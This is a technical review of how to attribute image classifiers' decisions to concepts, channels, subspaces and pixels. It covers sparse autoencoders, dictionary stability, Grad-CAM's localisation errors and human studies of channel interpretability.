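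CRAFT also maps where each concept appears, by differentiating the concept's strength with respect to the pixels. NMF has no explicit formula for this strength, so the method differentiates the conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. The maps marked the ground and the astronaut's trousers. These maps show which parts of the image activated each concept, while the Sobol index measures the concept's importance.

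### Subspaces chosen for relevance

NMF on activations can spend a direction on a background that the score ignores. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, avoid this by using the derivatives to choose the directions. They divide the space of channels into perpendicular subspaces, each spanned by the columns of a matrix $U_g$. A channel group is a special case, a subspace whose axes are channels. The contribution of a subspace at one position is

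$$R_g = (U_g^\top a)\cdot(U_g^\top d)$$

For LRP, $d$ is each channel's relevance divided by its activation. The subspaces together span the whole space, so $\sum_g U_g U_g^\top$ is the identity matrix and the contributions add up to exactly $a \cdot d$.

To find the one subspace with the highest average contribution, the researchers take the eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[ad^\top + da^\top]$ with the largest eigenvalues. Ordinary principal component analysis would use $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, which ignores the score. To find $K$ subspaces with different roles, they maximise

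$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (R^+_{gn})^2\Big)^{1/4}\right)^2$$

where $R^+_{gn}$ is the positive part of the contribution of subspace $g$ to sample $n$. Squaring favours subspaces that matter a lot for some samples over those that matter a little for all of them. The fourth root discourages one subspace from taking all the relevance. The algorithm starts from a random rotation and alternates gradient steps with steps that make the columns perpendicular again. For the label "basketball", four subspaces in a VGG-16 separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

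Chormai and colleagues compared these subspaces with groups of channels matched to labelled concepts. They traced the contribution of each subspace or channel group back to the pixels, removed the most relevant patches for all of them in parallel, and measured how quickly the class score fell.

| Division of the VGG-16 layer | With LRP (lower is better) | With Shapley values (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
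| None, a single map | 5.97 | 5.54 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 |
| Channel groups | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| Learned subspaces | 2.81 | 2.52 |

The learned subspaces did best, but random subspaces achieved more than half of the same improvement over a single map. The researchers also fitted the subspaces to each class's relevance but took the channel groups from concept labels, so channel groups chosen by relevance might have done better. Parts score higher on the test when they highlight different places, which doesn't guarantee that each part has one meaning.

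A comparison of single units chose both by relevance. One learned direction scored 5.36 with LRP, against 7.67 for the most relevant channel.

Perpendicular subspaces can't hold the ear direction in one and the wheel direction in another, because those two directions aren't perpendicular.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn more directions than there are channels, and they don't have to be perpendicular. It is a small network that computes feature strengths $f_i$ from the activations at one position and uses them to rebuild those activations:

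$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + w_0), \qquad a \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given position. TopK SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as inputs. Earlier researchers had found a family of channels that detect curves at different angles, but some angles had no channel. Some of the SAE features detected curves at those missing angles.

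One channel responded to curves in two very different orientations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected the feature for both curves was a failure of the SAE, and a stronger sparsity penalty weakened it while strengthening the other two. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on its settings.

Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic test. Researchers are still developing better tests. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) write that most evaluations of SAEs in vision rely on indirect measures or on looking at examples. Their own method is to match features to human-labelled concepts, then change one attribute of an image to see whether the matching feature responds.

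GoogLeNet's later layers consist of parallel branches with different filter sizes. Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches because she expected each feature to stay within one branch. When she trained an SAE on all the branches of one layer together, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Channel groups that followed the branches would therefore split many features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work but concludes that understanding the whole network will need automated methods.

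Gorton studied what the features respond to and did not attribute class scores to them. The decomposition makes this straightforward. If $e$ is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, then

$$a \cdot d = \sum_i f_i\,(v_i \cdot d) + b \cdot d + e \cdot d$$

The last two terms don't belong to any feature. Using $b$ instead of zero as the baseline for integrated gradients removes the first of them, but the error term remains, as the residual does in NMF.

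*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) eliminates the error term by changing the network. It puts a TopK SAE at a middle layer and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so the class score depends only on the SAE's features. The network consists of B-cos layers, which have no biases and multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. As a result, the feature contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixel contributions to each feature add up exactly to its activation.

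Adding the SAE lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by less than 3%. Each SAE feature also responded to more similar things in different images than the B-cos channels did. With similarity judged by another vision model, DINOv2, on a scale where a random concept scores 0, the features scored 0.37 and the channels 0.09. Deleting features in order of their contributions lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of their Sobol indices or gradients.

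In one earlier layer, deleting a few features caused accuracy to collapse because those features contributed to every decision. Such features can contribute heavily without explaining why the network chose one class over another. FaCT also explains only the altered network, so someone who already uses an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to replace it.

### What channels still offer

Channels need no extra training, and their contributions leave no residual apart from any error in the attribution method. Everyone who downloads the same trained network gets the same channels.

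The ReLU gives a better reason to treat channels as special than the next layer's weights do. It acts on each channel separately, so rotating the activations before a ReLU generally changes what the network computes, while the next layer's weights could undo a rotation applied after it. Each filter in the next layer also has a separate weight for every channel, but this is a weak argument against directions, because the filter's response to a direction is equally exact. It is $\sum_k w_k v_k$, where $w_k$ is the filter's weight for channel $k$ and $v_k$ is the direction's component in that channel.

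It may also be possible to repair polysemantic channels. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to identify them and split them into channels that each respond to one concept.

The most serious objection to learned dictionaries is that they can change from one training run to the next. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 directions on DINOv2, changing only the random seed. They matched directions from different runs to maximize their average cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical dictionaries.

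| Method | Variance in the activations explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants that allow negative activations. Fel and colleagues interpret the TopK figure to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run, but the same average could arise if every direction changed moderately.

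The relaxed archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of typical activations, which it finds by k-means clustering, plus a small correction. It seemed to combine the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of NMF.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the stability result. The archetypal runs all began with the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on a small language model with random starting points. After training, the average distance between a direction and its nearest match in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

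They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when all the activations share a large average. In DINOv2, the average similarity between different cluster centres was 0.298 and fell to about zero after they subtracted the average activation. Convex NMF also builds its directions from data points, so the shared average may have inflated its measured stability too.

Archetypal SAEs may also be better at finding single directions that indicate whether an object is present. Fel and colleagues tested this on collages of known objects. With a ResNet-50, archetypal SAEs reached 96% accuracy, compared with 82% for TopK SAEs.

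Ordinary NMF can have more than one solution as well. The appendix to *CRAFT* acknowledges this, but reports little variation between runs.

Training choices strongly affect stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so researchers may be able to flag features likely to be unstable without retraining. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, improved stability by requiring each feature's direction and its row of $W$ to have a dot product of 1, but tested this only on language models.

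Groups of features may be more stable than individual features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that change between runs individually have little effect but reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur. If the same is true of image classifiers, summing the contributions within such a subspace could give a reproducible map even when the individual features differ.

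## Does a deeper layer localise better, or explain less of the network?

Enlarging a 7 × 7 heatmap to cover a photograph 224 pixels wide turns each cell into a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Programs usually interpolate between the cells, which makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no detail. The evidence behind a cell may also lie outside its square, because the receptive fields at the end of VGG-16 are 212 pixels wide.

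Heatmaps from deep layers tend to fall more neatly on the object than pixel maps do. This could mean that deep layers show more accurately where the evidence is. But these maps also explain only the last steps of the network's calculation, which is an easier task.

### How far a cell reaches

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested whether a cell in a 7 × 7 grid depends only on the pixels beneath it. They changed the image in 500 small steps to push every channel in one cell towards zero, then recorded how much each pixel had changed and blurred the result.

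In a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on the body and the background. In a 34-layer face recognition network, positions in the top row depended on nearby pixels. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, the top-row positions depended on the centre of the face, so an enlarged heatmap could highlight the top of the picture when the evidence was further down.

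These are only a few examples, and the procedure finds the pixels that most easily change an activation, which may not be the ones that produced it. The examples still suggest that influence isn't always concentrated beneath the cell, and that concentration is the justification for enlarging a heatmap.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) took a version of VGG-16 with a final grid of 14 × 14 cells and permanently cut the connections from the bottom nine rows of cells to the rest of the network. The five remaining rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels in the image. But only the bottom 54 rows of pixels lost all influence on the output, so the five remaining rows of cells can draw on the top 170.

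### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually compute integrated gradients at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, so a difference between their results could come from the method or the layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) separated the two effects in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* by running each method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer.

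Their test images were 2 × 2 grids of photographs from four different classes. The network had classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. For a class whose photograph fills quadrant $q$, the localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls there:

$$L_q = \frac{\sum_{p \in q} R_p^+}{\sum_p R_p^+}$$

Here $R_p^+$ is the positive part of the attribution at pixel $p$ after the map is enlarged to the grid's size. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. The main experiments used VGG19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 maps per method.

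At the input, integrated gradients and gradient times input were almost as likely to put positive attribution outside the correct quadrant as inside it. At the final layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Across seven networks, their scores rose steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM did poorly everywhere except near the final layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over integrated gradients therefore comes from the layer where it is applied.

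In ResNet-152, the three methods have to agree at the final convolutional block, because only average pooling and one linear layer follow it. Their agreement in VGG19 is more informative because three fully connected layers follow its convolutions.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation didn't catch up in the same way. In most of the networks, average pooling gives every position the same gradient, so these two methods produce uniform maps at the final layer, where the information about location comes from the activations.

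The final-layer maps also explain very little of the network. In ResNet-152, they cover one of the 152 layers.

### Do missing biases explain the difference?

Gradient times activation leaves out the biases of all later layers, so it leaves out more at the input than at a deep layer. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes this as an exact sum for ReLU networks:

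$$f = \sum_{i,j} R^{(l)}_{ij} + \sum_{m>l}\sum_{i,j} B^{(m)}_{ij}$$

$R^{(l)}$ is gradient times activation at layer $l$, summed over channels, and $B^{(m)}$ is the same calculation with layer $m$'s biases in place of its activations.

To test whether the missing terms matter, she retrained a ResNet-50 while gradually shrinking its biases to zero. The network kept more than 99% of its performance. For a photograph of a gazelle, the original network gave a class score of 18.3, but the attributions at many layers had negative totals. Without biases, the attributions at every layer added up to the new score of 20.2.

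The signed maps became more accurate, but the best maps of absolute values hardly improved. Missing biases therefore explain some of the sign errors at early layers, but not why the best maps come from deeper layers.

### Disconnecting part of the image

In the grid test, every photograph can affect every class score. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed, so a map that marks both dogs could be correct.

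Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each quadrant its own classifier, so that only one quadrant could affect a given score. They also put photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class. They introduced the test in their earlier paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), using the smaller networks VGG11 and ResNet18.

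Integrated gradients and gradient times input localised almost perfectly at every layer, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection to the score. Grad-CAM's final-layer maps marked both photographs of the class, although one of them could not have affected the score.

The error comes from averaging the gradient over positions. Suppose a butterfly channel has an activation of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right quadrants and 0 elsewhere, and only the top-left quadrant is connected.

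| Quadrant | Activation | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grad-CAM multiplies the activations at both butterflies by the average gradient, ¼, so half of its attribution goes to the disconnected butterfly. LayerCAM avoids this by weighting each activation by its own gradient, or by zero if that gradient is negative.

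The results were similar in a milder version of the test, where the whole grid went through the convolutions together and only the classifiers were separate. Scores at earlier layers fell a little because receptive fields crossed the borders between photographs.

A high score on the disconnection test is weak evidence in a method's favour, because a map with random numbers in the connected quadrant and zeros elsewhere would get a perfect score. A low score is much more informative, since it shows that the method gives credit to something that had no effect.

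### Why relevance propagation is an exception

LRP localised well at all three depths. Rao and colleagues mainly used the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions. They suggest that this preserves the signs from the final layer back to the pixels, so the pixel map scores well mainly because the final layer does.

They tested this with a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, controlled by a parameter $\gamma$. Localisation was poor when $\gamma$ was 0.01 or below, particularly at the input, but good at every depth when $\gamma$ was larger.

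The same rule can also give relevance to disconnected quadrants. Rao and colleagues added a layer to VGG19 in which one neuron summed the activations from the disconnected quadrants and another output the negative of that sum. The two cancelled in the next layer, so the network's output stayed the same for every image. But the positive-only rule ignored the negative neuron and assigned almost all the relevance to the disconnected quadrants, which violates implementation invariance.

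### Smoothing the pixel map

The localisation score counts only positive attributions, so it penalises noisy maps. If two neighbouring pixels in the correct quadrant contribute 5 and −3, and two elsewhere contribute 4 and −5, the score is 5/(5 + 4) = 5/9. Adding each pair first gives 2 and −1, which raises the score to 1 without changing the total contribution.

Much of this cancelling has already happened in a deep map. Each position in the last layer of a large ResNet combines the contributions of 2,048 channels, compared with three colours at each position in a pixel map.

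Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps with a Gaussian kernel to reduce the noise. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the input then localised better than Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though the pixel maps explained the whole network. This result used a kernel 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on grids 448 pixels wide.

The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. Blurring with a kernel 129 pixels wide raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.30 to 0.78.

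Rao and colleagues explain this using the receptive field. In a ReLU network, summing gradient times input over all the inputs that a local output depends on gives that output, apart from the contribution of the biases. If the effective receptive field is small, blurring approximates this sum. On VGG11, blurring also worked better than SmoothGrad, and it needs no extra runs of the network.

Blurring gradient-times-input attributions didn't help in ResNets, or in a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values inside a network. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring makes the sign of each value nearly arbitrary, so the biases determine whether that value counts for or against a class. Gradient times input leaves out those biases. Blurring still improved integrated gradients on ResNet18.

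This result weakens the case for deep layers, but it doesn't support the argument that pixel maps have finer resolution, because a blur with a standard deviation of 64 pixels removes more detail than a grid of 32-pixel cells. The smoothed map's advantage is that it covers the whole network.

### Comparing maps at equal coarseness

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests how much coarseness affects scores. It uses the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a map lies inside the object's outline. In some maps, a whole region of pixels ties for brightest, and the usual rule counts a hit if any of them lies inside the outline.

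This rule favours KernelSHAP, which gives one value to each of 80 image patches. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP had the highest hit rate, 96.5%, but its brightest region typically contained about 1,000 pixels. Picking one of those pixels at random reduced the expected hit rate to 82.5%.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged every map over 16 × 16-pixel cells. The table shows the hit rates on 565 images before and after this averaging.

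| Method | VGG-16, original | VGG-16, averaged | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 73.8% | 81.2% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 77.0% | 86.0% | 63.5% | 74.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.2% | 91.5% | 78.9% | 91.9% |
| LRP with extra weight on positive contributions | 69.2% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 83.0% | 92.0% | 87.3% | 95.9% |

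All the rates went up, partly because a 16-pixel cell is more likely to overlap the object than a single pixel is, so the gaps between methods are more informative than the rates themselves. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's lead over LRP shrank from 3.1 percentage points to 0.1, and its lead over SmoothGrad fell by about half. On VGG-16, both leads almost disappeared.

Coarseness at this scale does not explain why plain and integrated gradients did worse than Grad-CAM. Plain gradients fell slightly further behind it on both networks, and integrated gradients barely closed the gap. Their noise may extend over more than 16 pixels, which would fit Rao and colleagues' results, where blurring over much larger areas continued to help.

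### Highlighting what the network cannot see

The disconnection test uses an artificial arrangement of classifiers, but Grad-CAM makes the same mistake in a network trained as a single classifier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained their masked VGG on ImageNet, where it reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy. They made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the bottom strip that the network couldn't use. Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted large parts of the strip.

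The cause is the same as in the butterfly example. If a dog channel raises the score in the visible part, its weight is positive everywhere, so the heatmap also highlights a dog in the strip.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V > 20$ filters, then max pooling and a linear layer that is disconnected from the lower half of the feature maps. At every position, including the disconnected ones, the expected Grad-CAM value is at least

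$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert$$

Here $m$ is the patch of image under the filter, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The bound is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, even if the network can't use that patch.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative values. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so before the ReLU the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem therefore predicts false highlights at a given position in about half of such networks. The trained network is better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

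Whether Grad-CAM has this problem depends on what comes after the chosen layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that their single linear layer is representative because most networks since ResNet have ended with one. But a ResNet averages over positions before its linear layer, so the problem can't occur at the last convolutional layer, though it can at earlier ones.

HiResCAM avoids the error at any layer because it multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing over channels. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife detection in aerial images, used HiResCAM and LayerCAM to avoid this error because the animals were often small or partly hidden. But neither method changes the size of the receptive fields, so the pixels that made a cell bright may still lie outside that cell's square of the image.

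### Recovering the lost resolution

Attributing to an earlier layer gives a finer map because earlier layers have larger grids. Grabska-Barwińska found that the benefits depend on the network. She measured how much of an image she could remove, starting with the pixels that a map rated least important, before the predicted class changed. For VGG-16, the best map averaged the absolute attributions from every layer except the input. For ResNet-50, the best map averaged the last two layers, and adding more layers made the map slightly worse.

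Another approach is to start at the final layer and trace its contributions back. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, call their version FG-CAM. It has three steps:

1. Multiply each channel of the last convolutional layer by its Grad-CAM weight, but keep the channels separate.
2. Pass these values back one layer at a time using LRP's positive-only rule, until they reach a layer with the desired resolution or the pixels.
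3. Add the channels together and remove negative values.

An optional step before the second reduces noise by subtracting each channel's average and then keeping only the largest 10% of the singular values, which preserves the main patterns the channels share.

Qiu and colleagues tested FG-CAM on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. The table shows how much of each map fell inside a box around the object, for 500 images in which the box covered at most half the picture.

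| Grid | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM | FG-CAM with noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 32.4% | 49.3% | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| 28 × 28 | 31.6% | 49.9% | 51.0% | 65.7% |
| 56 × 56 | 30.8% | 48.2% | 50.9% | 65.5% |

FG-CAM's localisation hardly changed as the grid became finer. Its results also changed little in a test that blurred the half of the pixels each map ranked lowest. The network's confidence dropped by 18.7% with the 14 × 14 maps and 19.7% with the 56 × 56 maps. With Grad-CAM, the drop rose from 44.5% to 83.8%.

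These are large improvements over Grad-CAM at an early layer, but that is a weak baseline because Grad-CAM is known to fail there. A comparison with an ordinary 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map enlarged to the same size would be more useful. Qiu and colleagues show such maps in a figure but don't include them in their measurements, so the results don't establish how much the extra resolution helps.

Rao and colleagues' explanation of LRP would also predict the steady scores. The positive-only rule keeps the signs from the final layer, so a finer map tends to highlight the same areas. The rule adds detail by following only positive contributions, even if negative ones determined which part of an object mattered. Sharp edges around a dog's ear could therefore come from the rule without showing exactly which pixels the network relied on.

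### What a localisation score measures

The grid test can show whether a map separates evidence for different classes, but not whether it captures fine detail. A map with only four cells, one for each photograph, could get a perfect score. A 7 × 7 map and a full-resolution map could therefore tie even if only the full-resolution map could show a hairline fracture.

Object outlines test location more finely, but they assume the evidence lies on the object. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a map that highlights the water will score worse than one that leaves it out. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the method with the best localisation on a vision transformer placed 71.1% of its attribution inside the outlines, but it did worse than the transformer version of LRP when the researchers altered the highest-rated pixels.

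Qiu and colleagues compared two versions of LRP and also found that a map can look more focused on an object while leaving out pixels the network needs. One version, which removes pixels that also support other classes, put 59.5% of its map inside the box, compared with 48.4% for ordinary LRP. However, when the network was given only the pixels each version rated highest, its confidence fell by 30.6% for this version and 25.5% for ordinary LRP.

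Scores are also hard to compare between layers, because at a deeper layer the map is coarser, more contributions cancel before scoring, and less of the network remains to explain. Any of these could improve the score. Blurring the pixel map to a similar coarseness removes some of the differences and makes the comparison fairer.

Splitting a deep layer into channel groups doesn't improve its spatial resolution, since every group map has the same grid and its channels have the same receptive fields. Splitting can also lower the localisation score. If positive and negative contributions cancel at a position outside the object, the score doesn't penalise the single map there, but it does penalise separate group maps that show the positive part.

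Comparing a deep layer's enlarged heatmap with a blurred pixel map of the same image can show whether the heatmap is misleading. If the pixel map is bright at the centre of a face and the heatmap is bright at the top, the deep layer's cells may depend on pixels outside their squares. The difference could also come from noise in the pixel map, so the next step would be to cover each area in turn and see which one changes the score.

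## Do people understand channel groups better than pixel maps?

The main argument for explaining a middle layer is that its channels mean more to people than pixels do. Localisation scores don't test this, because they measure where an attribution falls. The argument combines two claims. The first is that channels match ideas people already have, such as "dog" or "striped". The second is that explanations built from channels help people predict what the network will do or find out what is wrong with it. The first claim could be true and the second false, since someone might recognise every channel in an explanation and still be unable to guess how the network will label the next photograph.

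### Do channels match human concepts?

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the first claim by checking whether a channel's activations outline something that people have a word for. They built BRODEN, the labelled image set that Fong and Vedaldi later used for their learned combinations, and scored each channel in three steps:

1. Find the threshold $T_k$ that channel $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
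2. Enlarge the channel's feature map to the size of each image and mark the pixels where it exceeds $T_k$.
3. Compare the marked pixels, $M_k$, with the pixels labelled as concept $c$, $L_c$.

The comparison divides the area that the two regions share by the total area that they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

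A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size with a score of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29. But the method marks only 0.5% of positions, which limits how high the scores can be. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels can score at most about 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on it.

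In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. Among the last convolutional layers of different networks, ResNet's had detectors for the most concepts, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to classify scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a scene, such as a kitchen, requires recognising several objects in it.

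Bau and colleagues also checked the names with crowdworkers, for an AlexNet trained on scenes. The workers looked at 15 images that highlighted the regions where a channel responded most strongly, then said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The last two columns of the table cover only the channels counted in the first.

| Layer | Channels with a human-written name that workers accepted | Human names accepted by a second group | Automatic names accepted |
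|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names were much better in the fifth layer than in the first, but the human names were as good in the first layer as in the fourth. Early channels therefore look less meaningful in automatic scores partly because BRODEN has few words for the patterns they detect. Even in the fifth layer, the automatic names worked for only about 54% of all channels (71% of 76%), which means many channels in a group would have no reliable name.

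Bau and colleagues tested whether channels are easier to interpret than other directions by replacing the 256 channels in the fifth layer with 256 random perpendicular directions. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contained the same information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, also concludes that channels are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions would be. These results are a good reason to prefer channels to random mixtures of them, but they don't show that channels are better than learned combinations. Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations outlined most concepts at least as well as the best single channel did.

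### Can people tell what excites a channel?

People can understand a channel without having a word for it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 units, mostly channels, from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with synthesised images like those in Olah and colleagues' semantic dictionary.

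Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand. The researchers compared networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on one million to 400 million images. None did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of them. Two modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse.

The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply with real examples and fell close to chance with synthesised ones. This is a problem for attribution because a channel can contribute to a classification when its activation is far below its maximum, and the images that activate it most may then be a poor guide to what it detected.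 Choosing only channels that people find easy to understand wouldn't solve this, since a high score on the easy task didn't reliably carry over to the harder one.

For most of the networks, a layer's depth poorly predicted how well people understood its units. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, whose later layers were easier to understand. This seems to conflict with Network Dissection, but the two studies measure different things. Someone can recognise that a channel responds to a certain texture even if BRODEN has no label for that texture.

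An earlier experiment tested whether people could tell which part of an image excites a channel, a question closer to attribution. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each, with a square patch covering part of each copy. A grid search placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would excite the channel more. Different groups of 50 people saw different kinds of examples.

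| Example images | Crowdworkers correct | Two of the researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthesised images | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

Synthesised images gave crowdworkers no advantage over photographs in this test, although Olah and colleagues preferred the synthesised ones. The examples helped only a little. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible required no information about the channel and was correct 63% of the time.

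The task may underestimate what people learned from the examples. The patch was 90 pixels wide and could cover several features at once. For some photographs, the two copies also activated the channel about equally. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger.

### Do channels help people understand the network?

Understanding channels is useful only if it helps people understand the network's answers. Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, tested whether ordinary saliency maps help in this way. They trained networks on photographs with captions such as "cab" written into them. The captions were correct for some networks and unreliable for others. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out which ones relied on the text. Fifty crowdworkers then used saliency maps to judge how important the caption and the picture were. They identified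 the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

TCAV's scores matched the networks' behaviour well, but the participants saw only the saliency maps. The experiment is therefore evidence against pixel maps, but it doesn't show that people would have done better with concept directions.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, showed people explanations based on channels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is the version of LRP that Kondapaneni and colleagues used to make a separate map for each neuron. It can also follow a set of channels at once. Each channel passes back the same relevance regardless of which other channels are in the set, so if every channel in a layer belongs to exactly one set, the sets' pixel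 maps add up to the ordinary LRP map. CRP could produce group maps at full image resolution, although Achtibat and colleagues mostly show one channel at a time.

They explain each channel with the images in which it contributes most to a class score, rather than those that activate it most, and they hide the parts of each image that didn't matter. This can change what the channel seems to detect. For example, some VGG-16 channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images with the highest contributions suggested that they detected written characters.

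For the human study, the researchers trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the network's classification. A different group of 25 people saw each method's explanations.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't | Average |
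|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

Ordinary LRP and SHAP, another method that attributes to pixels, fell between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. LRP is the closest comparison to CRP, which divides the same relevance by channel. But the people who saw CRP also saw example images, and a row of examples with black borders could reveal the answer without any heatmap. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the channels from that of the examples. It also tested only one artifact, and the participants knew what to look for.

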